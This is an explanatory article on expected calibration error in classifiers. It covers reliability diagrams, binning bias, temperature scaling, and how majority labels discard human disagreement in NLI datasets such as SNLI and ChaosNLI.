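# Expected calibration error and agreement with human label distributions

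## Predicted probabilities, calibration and human labels

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "spam" and "not spam". Most modern classifiers also output a probability for every class, and researchers evaluate those probabilities in two main ways. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap between a model's confidence in its predictions and how often they are correct. The other method has many people label the same input and compares the model's probability for each class with the share of people who chose it. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

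Suppose 100 people read two sentences and say how the second relates to the first. Of the 100, 62 answer "entailment" (if the first sentence is true, so is the second), 25 answer "neutral" and 13 answer "contradiction". Given the same pair, a model assigns these labels probabilities of 0.62, 0.25 and 0.13, which exactly match the distribution of the people's answers.

Standard scoring treats only the answer with the most votes, entailment, as correct. The model's top answer is also entailment, so it is scored as right. Over a hundred items with the same split, it would be right every time while giving its answer only a 62% chance. By the usual standard, it would be underconfident by 38 percentage points. This happens because the vote count removes human disagreement from the labels, while the model's probabilities still reflect it. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan,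 Aziz and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem.

### What the model outputs

The task in the example is natural language inference, in which the model predicts whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI, a dataset of 570,152 premise-hypothesis pairs. The premises are photo captions, and paid crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses. One pair has the premise "A soccer game with multiple males playing" and the hypothesis "Some men are playing a sport". All five people who labelled it chose entailment.

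Other pairs have no obvious answer. Bowman and colleagues give the example of two sentences that each report the sinking of a boat, one in the Pacific and the other in the Atlantic. A reader can correctly label the pair contradictory if they take both sentences to describe the same event, or neutral if they imagine two boats. Grounding every pair in a photo caption reduced this ambiguity in SNLI but did not remove it.

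A neural network arrives at its probabilities by computing a raw score for each class and then converting the scores with a function called softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_k is the raw score for class k. Raw scores of 1.56, 0.65 and 0 give roughly 0.62, 0.25 and 0.13. The results always lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, but that doesn't guarantee they are trustworthy as probabilities.

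Confidence is the probability that a model gives to its most likely class, which is 0.62 in the example. It does not show how the model divides the other 0.38 between neutral and contradiction. Accuracy is the share of items on which the model's most likely class is correct. A model has a confidence for each item, but accuracy is only meaningful over a set of items, because on a single item the model can only be right or wrong.

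### Calibration

Calibration links the two. A model is calibrated if, among the predictions it makes with probability p, a fraction p turn out correct. The idea is familiar from weather forecasting, and Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, introduces it that way: if a forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain on a number of days, it should rain on about 70% of them. In symbols, for a classifier,

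P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

The vertical bar means "given that", so the left-hand side is the chance that the model's answer is correct among the items on which its confidence is p. Most later work uses the definition in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), which gives the example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct.

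The definition applies to groups of predictions. A single day, wet or dry, cannot confirm or refute a 70% forecast of rain, but the record over many days with that forecast can. The condition must also hold separately at each level of confidence. A forecaster who is overconfident at 90% and underconfident at 60% is miscalibrated at both levels, even if the errors cancel out on average.

A model is overconfident if its confidence is higher than its accuracy and underconfident if it is lower. The Met Office's *Reliability and sharpness diagrams* illustrates overconfidence with seasonal forecasts that give unusually warm temperatures a 65% probability when they occur about 55% of the time. Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks of their day were also overconfident. A 110-layer image classifier was more accurate than a much smaller and older network, but its average confidence was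 well above its accuracy, whereas the older network's confidence and accuracy nearly matched.

People act on predicted probabilities. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out that a radiologist who reads 90% confidence in a diagnosis as the chance that it is correct may cut back on follow-up checks. That reading assumes that there is a correct answer to compare with. A rain forecast can be checked against a gauge the next morning, but a label for a pair of sentences can only be checked by asking people, who may disagree.

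### From votes to labels

Dataset builders can turn several people's votes on an item into a majority label, which is the class with the most votes, or a soft label, which gives each class's share of the votes. In the example, the majority label is "entailment" and the soft label is (0.62, 0.25, 0.13). The table gives both labels for that invented item and for three real items from ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 votes per item. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) built ChaosNLI by collecting new votes on existing items, as described in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*

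| Premise / hypothesis (paraphrased) | Majority label | Soft label (entailment, neutral, contradiction) |
|---|---|---|
| A marathon runner chats with a friend mid-race / A man is running | Entailment | (1.00, 0.00, 0.00) |
| The invented item | Entailment | (0.62, 0.25, 0.13) |
| An old woman weaves a pattern on a loom / She is sewing | Entailment | (0.35, 0.31, 0.34) |
| A woman with headphones on sits on a bench / She is listening to music | Neutral | (0.07, 0.93, 0.00) |

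The marathon runner and the weaver get the same majority label, although everyone agrees about the runner and people split almost evenly three ways about the weaver. The majority label discards both the size of the majority and the views of the minority. A 62/25/13 split and a 62/0/38 split both become "entailment", though in the second case more than a third of people chose the opposite label. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributions In, Distributions Out* that scoring models only on majority labels penalises honest uncertainty. They consider a model that reports 60% confidence on a 60–40 split more valuable than one that falsely reports certainty.

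Some items get no final label because annotators disagree too much. Bowman and colleagues sent about a tenth of SNLI's pairs to four extra annotators, giving each pair five labels including the original author's, and required at least three to match. About 2% of these pairs had no such majority, and the team excluded them from both training and evaluation. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017) did the same for MultiNLI, a later collection covering more genres of text. So among the validated pairs, the ones on which people disagree most are missing from the standard test.

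A soft label preserves the split in annotators' votes, but those vote shares only estimate the human label distribution, which is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator gives each label to the item. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the number of votes. If the true share for entailment is 0.62, the share among 100 independent voters will typically miss it by about 5 percentage points, and the share among five voters by about 22. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), a study of how severe people judge cyberbullying comments to be, notes that with its five labels per comment, even a model that predicted exactly how the whole pool of annotators would split could not match the sampled labels exactly.

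Small panels also make the majority label unstable. Suppose 62% of a population would choose "entailment", 25% "neutral" and 13% "contradiction", and a label needs at least three votes from a random panel of five. The majority label will be "entailment" about 72% of the time, "neutral" 10% and "contradiction" 2%. In the remaining 16% of cases, no label will get three votes.

ChaosNLI shows this happening with real votes. Nie and colleagues took SNLI and MultiNLI items whose majority label had received only three of the five original votes, and collected 100 new votes on each. The majority label changed on 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MultiNLI items. One of these is the item about the woman with the headphones, where entailment received three of the original five votes but only seven of the new 100. Nie and colleagues chose the items for weak agreement, and the changed labels make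 up roughly 4% and 5% of the full sets of about 10,000 items from which they drew them. Chance is not the only possible cause of the changes, since one of the five original votes came from the worker who had written the hypothesis with a label already in mind.

A single human label distribution for each item is an idealisation. Baan and colleagues assume that annotators draw their labels independently from one shared distribution, but acknowledge that the votes may come from groups of people who see the item differently. A 62/25/13 split could come from a population in which everyone is unsure, or from three groups that are each quite sure of a different label.

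### Three meanings of "reliability"

Papers on all of these topics use the word "reliability", and they mean different things by it.

Forecasters call calibration "reliability". Murphy and Winkler (1977) used the word in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, which reported that American weather forecasters could give reliable probabilities of rain. The World Meteorological Organization's Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research defines reliability as the average agreement between forecast values and observed values, and lists it separately from accuracy and from sharpness, the tendency to issue probabilities near 0 or 1. The name "reliability diagram", for a plot of accuracy against confidence, comes from this tradition.

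Researchers who work with human labels use "reliability" to mean agreement among annotators. Artstein and Poesio write in *Inter-Coder Agreement for CL* that data are reliable if coders can be shown to agree on the categories they assign. The usual statistics correct for chance agreement. Fleiss' kappa, for instance, is 0 when annotators agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Bowman and colleagues reported an overall kappa of 0.70 for SNLI, which means that two annotators agree about 80% of the time, given three labels in roughly equal use. Two people drawn from the population behind the 62/25/13 item would agree only 46% of the time, so the item is unreliable data in this sense, regardless of any model's predictions.

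Engineers mean dependability in use. NIST, the US standards agency, takes its definition in the AI Risk Management Framework from an international standard: a reliable item does what is required of it without failing, over a stated period and under stated conditions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, split this into four parts for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by taking actions:

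- consistency, whether repeated runs give the same result
- robustness, whether performance survives faults and rewordings
- predictability, whether the agent's confidence signals when it will fail
- safety, how bad the failures are

They measure these with twelve metrics, one of which is a calibration score equal to 1 minus ECE. Their overall reliability score leaves this out and measures predictability with the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between confidence and outcome. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) also places calibration within predictability, along with discrimination, the ability of a confidence score to separate successes from failures.

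ECE measures reliability in the forecaster's sense, by averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of predictions with similar confidence. A low ECE does not show that the annotators agreed, or that the system will keep working when someone rewords the input. Annotator agreement still affects ECE, because accuracy depends on which label counts as correct, and a different panel of five people could have chosen a different label for items like the 62/25/13 pair.

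## How expected calibration error and reliability diagrams are computed

ECE needs two facts about each prediction: the model's confidence, and whether its most likely class matches the majority label or the single label that the dataset supplies. The calculation has four steps:

1. Record each prediction's confidence, and a 1 if the prediction is correct or a 0 if it is wrong.
2. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins, and put each prediction into the bin that contains its confidence.
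3. Work out the accuracy and the mean confidence in each bin.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two in each bin, and average these gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions.

As a formula,

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Here n is the number of predictions, B_m is the set of predictions in bin m, and |B_m| is the size of that set. The accuracy acc(B_m) is the share of those predictions that are correct, and conf(B_m) is their mean confidence. The sum runs over all M bins. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, so bin m holds predictions with confidence above (m − 1)/M and at most m/M. The error is reported as either a fraction or a percentage.

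The table applies this to 20 invented predictions on a three-class task, with five bins. The highest of three probabilities is always at least a third, so the lowest bin is empty and adds nothing.

| Bin | Confidences | Correct | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap | Gap × share of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | none | – | – | – | – | 0 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 0.36, 0.38 | 1 of 2 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.013 |
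| 0.4–0.6 | 0.45, 0.50, 0.55, 0.58 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.046 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.64, 0.68, 0.72, 0.76 | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.040 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 0.85, 0.88, 0.91, 0.93, 0.95, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98, 0.98, 0.99 | 8 of 10 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.14 | 0.070 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.169, or about 17 percentage points. The model is underconfident in the 0.2–0.4 and 0.4–0.6 bins and overconfident in the two bins above them. ECE doesn't show the direction of these errors because it uses absolute values.

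### Reading a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram keeps the direction of the errors. It has mean confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis, with one point per bin and a diagonal line where the two are equal. The example gives four points:

- (0.37, 0.50) and (0.52, 0.75), above the diagonal, where the model is underconfident
- (0.70, 0.50) and (0.94, 0.80), below the diagonal, where it is overconfident

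The vertical distance from a point to the diagonal is the gap between that bin's accuracy and its average confidence. If a model is overconfident in every bin, all its points lie below the diagonal.

The points look equally important, but the last one represents ten predictions and the first only two. With two predictions, accuracy can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so even a perfectly calibrated model could not put the first point on the diagonal. The last point is also weak evidence of overconfidence, because a calibrated model with those ten confidences would get eight or fewer right about 11% of the time. If the same point were based on 1,000 predictions, the model would almost certainly be overconfident.

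For this reason, a reliability diagram should come with the number of predictions in each bin. Guo and colleagues warn that the diagram alone does not show these numbers, and they plot a histogram of confidences above theirs. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) write in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* that forecasters traditionally do the same. One of their examples uses a summer of daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger. With ten bins, the diagram spikes sharply upward near a forecast of 0.25, which they attribute to a bin with very few forecasts.

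Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, proposed adding consistency bars, which show the range in which each point could fall by chance if the forecasts were calibrated. To draw them, one repeatedly generates random outcomes with the forecast probabilities and recalculates the frequency in each bin. A point outside its bar is hard to explain by chance. In the 20-prediction example, all four points would fall inside bars that cover 90% of the simulated results, so the ECE of 0.169 does not prove that the model is miscalibrated.

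### The quantity that ECE estimates

The binned score is an estimate of a quantity defined over every item that the model might meet:

E | P(correct | confidence) − confidence |

E stands for the average over those items. The formula compares each exact confidence level with the chance of being correct at that level.

True calibration error is impossible to calculate directly from a test set because confidence is a continuous number. A confidence of 0.9137 may occur only once, and the accuracy at that level is then either 0 or 1. Giving every prediction its own bin can therefore produce a large error even for a perfectly calibrated model. If such a model's confidences are all very close to 0.8, it would be off by 0.2 on the 80% of items it gets right and by 0.8 on the 20% it gets wrong. The average would be 0.32, though the model's true calibration error is zero.

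Wider bins avoid this by pooling predictions with similar confidence, but they slightly change what the score measures. As the test set grows, the score approaches the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, which is not quite the gap at each level of confidence. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, distinguish two errors in the estimate. Pooling can only lower the estimate, while chance variation within the bins raises it, and the size of both errors depends on the choice of bins.

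### A lower bound that does not depend on the bins

However one draws the bins, ECE is never smaller than the difference between overall accuracy and mean confidence. To prove this, let c_i be 1 if prediction i is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let p_i be its confidence. Accuracy and mean confidence in a bin are both sums divided by the bin's size, which cancels against the weight in the formula:

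ECE = (1/n) Σ_m | Σ_{i in B_m} (c_i − p_i) |

The absolute value of a total is never larger than the total of the absolute values, so

ECE ≥ (1/n) | Σ_i (c_i − p_i) | = | overall accuracy − mean confidence |

In the worked example, accuracy is 14/20, or 0.70, and mean confidence is 0.751, so the bound is 0.051, less than a third of the ECE. The rest of the ECE comes from gaps that cancel in the overall averages, since the model is underconfident in some bins and overconfident in others. If every gap had the same sign, ECE would equal the bound. The same inequality holds for the population quantity.

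Readers can use the bound to check a reported ECE without the individual predictions. The bound also means that the earlier model, which matched a 62/25/13 split and was 38 points underconfident, has an ECE of at least 0.38 however the predictions are binned.

Overestimates and underestimates can also cancel within a bin, and ECE then misses them. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, which tests classifiers on tissue images from several medical centres, avoids one form of this cancellation by computing calibration separately on each held-out part of the data and then averaging. The disease is more common in some parts than in others, so pooling them would let overestimates in one offset underestimates in another.

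### Maximum calibration error

Maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap in any bin:

MCE = max_m |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

The maximum calibration error in the worked example is 0.23, from the 0.4–0.6 bin. Guo and colleagues suggest this measure for high-risk uses, where the worst case may matter more than the average.

MCE is much less stable than ECE because it does not weight bins by the number of predictions they hold. Changing one prediction from wrong to right shifts its bin's accuracy by 1/|B_m| but changes ECE by at most 1/n. If the fourth prediction in the 0.4–0.6 bin had also been correct, MCE would have risen from 0.23 to 0.48, and ECE from 0.169 to 0.219.

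### From rain forecasts to neural networks

Meteorologists were discussing the shortcomings of the reliability diagram by 1977, but machine-learning papers usually credit it to work that the statisticians Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg published in 1983. Their technical report from the same year, *On Comparing Probability Forecasters* (DeGroot and Fienberg, 1983), uses two functions to describe a rain forecaster. ν(x) is how often the forecaster announces probability x, and ρ(x) is how often it rains after that announcement. The forecaster is calibrated if ρ(x) = x for every x that the forecaster uses. A reliability diagram plots ρ(x) against x, and the accompanying histogram plots ν(x).

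In this notation, ECE would be Σ_x ν(x) |ρ(x) − x|. This needs no bins because DeGroot and Fienberg assume that forecasters choose from a fixed list of probabilities. The probabilities from neural networks aren't restricted to such a list, which is why bins became part of the definition.

DeGroot and Fienberg also point out that a forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every day is well calibrated but useless. They therefore rank calibrated forecasters by "refinement", roughly how far their forecasts spread towards 0 and 1. They prove that any proper scoring rule, one under which forecasters do best by announcing the probability they believe, splits into a calibration part and a refinement part. For the Brier score, the calibration part is a weighted average of the squared gaps in the reliability diagram, which the meteorologists Zhu and Ebert call "the weighted error of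 the reliability curve". ECE uses absolute gaps instead of squared ones and leaves out refinement.

Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2014) introduced ECE and MCE in *Binary Classifier Calibration* to test methods for correcting the probabilities of two-class models. Most researchers now cite their paper from a year later, *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*, which repeats the definitions. Their version sorts predictions into ten bins by the probability of the positive class, such as "spam", and compares the mean probability in each bin with the share of items that are positive.

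Guo and colleagues adapted the measure to any number of classes by using only the top class. For a two-class model, this version can disagree with the binary one. Suppose a filter gives half of all messages a 0.1 probability of being spam, and 20% of those are spam. It gives the other half a probability of 0.9, and all of those are spam. In the binary version, the gap is 0.1 in both groups, so the ECE is 0.1. In the top-class version, every prediction has a confidence of 0.9, so all the messages fall into one group. Accuracy is 80% in one half and 100% in the other, which averages to 90%, so the ECE is zero.

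### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling corrects a trained model's confidence with a single number. It divides every raw score by a temperature T before applying softmax:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

At temperature T = 1, which leaves the model unchanged, the raw scores 1.56, 0.65 and 0 give probabilities of 0.62, 0.25 and 0.13. The probabilities become 0.48, 0.30 and 0.22 at T = 2, and 0.83, 0.13 and 0.04 at T = 0.5. Very high temperatures make all classes almost equally probable, and temperatures near zero put almost all the probability on the top class. Accuracy stays the same because changing the temperature doesn't change the order of the classes.

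Guo and colleagues choose T using a validation set, which is labelled data that the model did not train on. They pick the temperature that minimises the negative log-likelihood, which is the sum of −log(p) over the items, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. This loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. The search takes a fraction of a second. *Improving the Finite Sample Estimation of Average Treatment Effects* (2024) describes an alternative by Clarté and colleagues, who choose the temperature at which mean confidence equals accuracy. This brings the lower bound on ECE to zero on the validation data, but ECE itself can still be above zero.

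A single temperature cannot correct both overconfidence and underconfidence. In the 20-prediction example, any temperature above 1 would lower all 20 confidences, which would help the overconfident predictions above 0.6 but make the underconfident ones below 0.6 worse. Temperature scaling works well in practice because models usually don't have this mix of errors. Minderer and colleagues attribute a large part of miscalibration to models being too confident, or not confident enough, on average.

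### What Guo and colleagues found in 2017

Guo and colleagues trained the leading network designs of the time on six image datasets and four document datasets. They fitted each correction on validation data and measured ECE with 15 bins on a separate test set. Before any correction, ECE was typically between 4% and 10%. The table gives some of their image results. CIFAR-100 has tiny pictures in 100 classes, ImageNet has photographs in 1,000 classes, and SVHN has house numbers from street photographs. The number after a network's name is its depth in layers.

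| Network and dataset | Test error | ECE before | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet 5, CIFAR-100 | 44.92% | 4.85% | 2.02% |
| ResNet 110, CIFAR-100 | 27.83% | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| DenseNet 161, ImageNet | 22.57% | 6.28% | 1.99% |
| ResNet 152, ImageNet | 22.31% | 5.48% | 1.86% |
| ResNet 152, SVHN | 1.98% | 0.44% | 0.17% |

The low figure for SVHN partly reflects how easy the task is. A model that is overconfident in every bin has an ECE equal to its mean confidence minus its accuracy, which cannot exceed its error rate.

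More flexible corrections did not do better than temperature scaling. Matrix scaling, which fits a full matrix instead of a single temperature, raised the ECE of the 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 to 25.49% because it had so many parameters that it overfitted the validation set. The MCE results were erratic. On a film-review task with five sentiment grades, temperature scaling cut ECE from 6.71% to 2.56% but raised MCE from 27.85% to 44.75%. Guo and colleagues caution that MCE seems very sensitive to the binning and poorly suited to small test sets.

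They also looked for the source of the overconfidence. ECE grew as they made networks deeper or wider, when they added batch normalisation (which stabilises training by rescaling a network's internal signals), and when they weakened the penalty on large weights. They offer a plausible mechanism, though they do not claim to have shown that these changes cause miscalibration. Once a network classifies nearly all its training items correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by becoming more confident. In one run, the test loss rose late in training even as test error fell from 29% to 27%.

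### Newer image classifiers

These results suggested that more accurate networks would keep getting worse calibrated. Minderer and colleagues tested this on 180 image models from 16 families and found no such general trend. Some of the newest and most accurate families, including the Vision Transformer, were also among the best calibrated. The two best-calibrated families did not use convolutions, the sliding filters used by the networks in the 2017 study. Within most families, however, larger models had somewhat higher ECE. The amount of training data made little difference. When the team trained one network on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images, its ECE after temperature scaling was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 respectively.

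*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that three newer designs, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were underconfident on ImageNet. ConvNeXt was more accurate than a Vision Transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but had a higher ECE (0.094 against 0.038). After temperature scaling, ConvNeXt had the lower ECE (0.016 against 0.021). Most of the original difference in ECE was therefore due to an easily corrected error in average confidence.

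Temperature scaling can increase ECE when the data change. Hekler and colleagues also tested the models on images with added noise, blur and other damage, at five levels of severity. As the damage increased, the newer models' accuracy fell towards their overly low confidence, so their ECE fell too. Temperature scaling had already removed that underconfidence on clean images. At the two most severe levels, EVA's ECE was 0.018 and 0.034 higher with temperature scaling than without it.

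The ranking of designs also did not carry over to medicine. On four medical image datasets, Hekler and colleagues found that convolutional networks were consistently better calibrated than transformers, regardless of generation.

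## How the choice of bins changes the score

ECE depends on the bins as well as the predictions. In an example from Pavlovic, the ECE of nine predictions from a classifier of cats, dogs and toads is 0.104 with five equal-width bins and 0.176 with ten. One of the nine confidences is exactly 0.70, on the edge between two of the ten bins, and moving it from the lower bin to the upper one raises the ECE to 0.236.

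Nine predictions are too few to measure calibration, but binning also distorts scores on large test sets, because overconfidence and underconfidence still cancel out in wide bins and chance variation still affects narrow ones.

### Cancellation in wide bins

Suppose a model makes half its predictions with a confidence of 0.82 and gets 92% of them right. It makes the other half with a confidence of 0.88 and gets 78% right. In each half, its confidence differs from its accuracy by 0.10. A single bin from 0.8 to 0.9 has a mean confidence of (0.82 + 0.88)/2 = 0.85 and an accuracy of (0.92 + 0.78)/2 = 0.85, so the ECE is zero. Splitting the bin at 0.85 separates the two halves, and the ECE becomes 0.10.

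Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, give a more extreme example. A two-class model makes 450 predictions with a confidence of 0.52, all wrong, and 550 with a confidence of 0.58, all correct. With ten bins, all 1,000 share the bin from 0.5 to 0.6, and the ECE is 0.003. With twenty bins, a boundary at 0.55 would separate the two groups, and the ECE would be 0.465.

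Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that with unlimited data, binning can never raise the calibration error. Let r be the accuracy at an exact level of confidence, minus that confidence. The true error is the average of |r|. The binned error first averages r within each bin and only then takes the absolute value. An average can't be further from zero than the average of the absolute values, so

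Σ_m P(B_m) |E[r | B_m]| ≤ Σ_m P(B_m) E[|r| | B_m] = E|r|

Here P(B_m) is the share of predictions that fall in bin m, and E[r | B_m] is the average of r within that bin. The two sides are equal if r never changes sign inside a bin. If a model is overconfident at every level, no positive and negative values of r cancel, so the two sides are equal however wide the bins are.

By the same argument, splitting a bin can never lower the error when data are unlimited. Going from 10 to 20 equal-width bins splits every bin in two, so the error can only rise or stay the same. Going from 10 to 15 moves some of the edges, so the error can go up or down.

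Kumar and colleagues also show that, for any set of bins, cancellation can make the binned error zero even when the true error is at least 0.49. In their example, all the confidences are close to 0.5, and within each bin the outcome is always positive for the lower confidences and always negative for the higher ones.

Real networks are unlikely to behave like that, but the team found signs of cancellation in an ImageNet classifier with 64.3% accuracy. They used 20,000 images to correct its confidence with Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve from confidence to accuracy. They chose bin edges on another 5,000 images and measured the error on the remaining 25,000. With 15 bins the error was about 0.02, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice that. These figures use squared gaps, but ECE showed the same pattern. On CIFAR-10, which has a smaller test set, the ECE results were inconclusive.

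### Noise in narrow bins

Chance can also create a gap where there is no miscalibration. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model makes n predictions in one bin, all with confidence p. The accuracy in the bin will vary by chance around p, with a standard deviation of

σ = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Unless n is small, this variation roughly follows a normal distribution. ECE takes the absolute value of the gap, so chance deviations in both directions count as error. The mean absolute value of a normal variable centred on zero is σ√(2/π), which gives

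expected gap ≈ √(2p(1 − p)/(πn))

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model makes 1,000 predictions with confidences close to 0.75, and the bin edges divide them equally among 15 bins. Each bin has about 67 predictions, and its expected gap is √(2 × 0.75 × 0.25/(π × 67)), or about 0.042. The expected ECE is the average of these gaps, so it is also about 0.042. If all 1,000 predictions were in one bin, the expected ECE would be about 0.011.

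With M equally filled bins and N predictions in total, the expected ECE is proportional to √(M/N). The table gives the expected ECE for a perfectly calibrated model with confidences near 0.75.

| Predictions | 5 bins | 15 bins | 50 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.035 | 0.060 | 0.109 |
| 1,000 | 0.024 | 0.042 | 0.077 |
| 10,000 | 0.008 | 0.013 | 0.024 |
| 50,000 | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.011 |

For the 20 invented predictions in the previous section, whose ECE was 0.169, noise alone would produce about 0.137 on average.

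Noise affects squared gaps too. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) gives the expected squared error for a perfectly calibrated model whose probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. With K equal-width bins and n predictions, it is almost exactly K/(6n) when n is much larger than K. For 15 bins and 1,000 predictions, the expected squared error is 0.0025, and its square root is 0.05.

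The best number of bins is therefore a compromise, which *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) expresses as a signal-to-noise ratio. For small errors, the ratio is about nε²/√(2N), where ε is the binned error, n the number of predictions and N the number of bins. Adding bins helps until they are narrow enough to reveal the miscalibration. After that, quadrupling the number of bins halves the ratio.

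### How large the bias is for realistic models

The true calibration error of a real network is unknown, so Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated models whose true error they knew. Using the published outputs of ten image classifiers, they fitted a smooth distribution of confidences and a smooth curve from confidence to accuracy for each one. They then drew 1,000 artificial test sets from these fits, measured the calibration error of each with 15 bins, and compared the average with the true value. They used squared gaps throughout.

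The bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models. With 5,000 predictions, the standard equal-width estimate could still be 2 percentage points too high for such a model. With 200 predictions, an estimate of 12% could mean a true error of either 5% or 8%, depending on how the confidences were distributed. This makes it hard to correct a published score, because the size of the correction depends on the model. The number of bins that gave the least bias grew with the size of the test set.

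Roelofs and colleagues also found that, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, they needed more than 10,000 predictions to detect a true calibration error of 2%. With fewer than 500, they could reliably detect only errors above 10%.

Their estimator, ECE-sweep, chooses the number of bins automatically. It starts with two bins that hold equal numbers of predictions and adds more as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next. The idea is that a reasonable model should not become less accurate as it becomes more confident, so any fall is probably noise. In the realistic simulations, ECE-sweep's average absolute bias was about 30% smaller than that of an older method that subtracts an estimate of the noise, but the older method was less biased for perfectly calibrated models.

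The team also used estimates of calibration error to choose one of three corrections for each of the ten classifiers: temperature scaling, histogram binning or isotonic regression. Histogram binning replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin on validation data, and isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. The standard estimate led to the correction that was actually best for three classifiers, and ECE-sweep did so for seven.

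These comparisons favour ECE-sweep somewhat, because every accuracy curve the team fitted rises with confidence, so the simulated models always satisfy the assumption ECE-sweep relies on. "Truly best" also means best according to the fitted curves.

### Rankings of recalibration methods

Nixon and colleagues tested whether different calibration measures agree about which correction works best. They built 32 measures from five choices with two options each:

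- bins of equal width, or bins with equal numbers of predictions
- only the top class, or every class
- all classes pooled, or a separate score for each class
- all probabilities, or only those above 0.01
- absolute gaps, or squared gaps

They applied eight corrections to one network trained on CIFAR-10 and ranked them by each measure. The table shows the ranks of four corrections under four of the measures, with 1 as the best. All four measures use only the top class.

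| Correction | ECE | ECE with equally filled bins | ECE by class | ECE by class, squared gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Isotonic regression | 5 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Histogram binning, bootstrap version | 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Histogram binning, separate for each class | 6 | 6 | 1 | 8 |

Temperature scaling drops from first to fifth when only the type of bin changes. Class-by-class histogram binning goes from first to last when the score uses squared gaps instead of absolute ones. All the rankings come from a single network, and the best corrections have similar scores, so chance may explain some of these changes. Even so, whether one correction beats another can depend on the type of bin or gap, which many papers hardly discuss.

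Measures also tend to give better scores to corrections that resemble them. Ordinary histogram binning cut the network's ECE from 0.024 to 0.007, but a version of ECE that scores each class separately fell only from 0.030 to 0.021. Histogram binning adjusts confidence to match accuracy across all classes pooled together. ECE pools the classes too, so errors in different classes can still cancel out.

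The number of bins also changed the rankings. Nixon and colleagues varied it from 10 to 50 and calculated how well the resulting rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Agreement averaged 0.59 for equally filled bins, which the team recommends, and 0.37 for equal-width bins. They also recommend squared gaps, but their evidence for this is mixed. Measures with squared gaps agreed with each other better on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST but worse on MNIST, and their rankings were more sensitive to the number of bins.

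### Small changes that cause large jumps

True calibration error is discontinuous, so a tiny change in a model's confidences can change it a lot. Suppose a model is right on 90% of the items in one half of a dataset and 70% in the other. If it gives every prediction a confidence of 0.80, it is perfectly calibrated. If its confidence instead is 0.799 on the first half and 0.801 on the second, the two halves no longer share a confidence level. Each is then off by 0.101, and the true error rises from 0 to 0.101.

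Binned ECE jumps only when predictions cross a bin edge. In this example it also rises to 0.101 with ten equal-width bins, because 0.8 is an edge. If the accuracies and confidences were all 0.05 higher, both halves would stay in the bin from 0.8 to 0.9, and the ECE would remain zero.

Bin edges matter most when many confidences have the same value, which is common when a language model states its confidence in words or numbers. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2's stated confidences on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, were mostly a few round numbers such as 90, 95 and 100. Its ECE differed by up to about 13% (relative) between 10 and 20 bins. If each bin includes its upper edge, 95 and 100 share a bin when there are 10 bins but not when there are 20.

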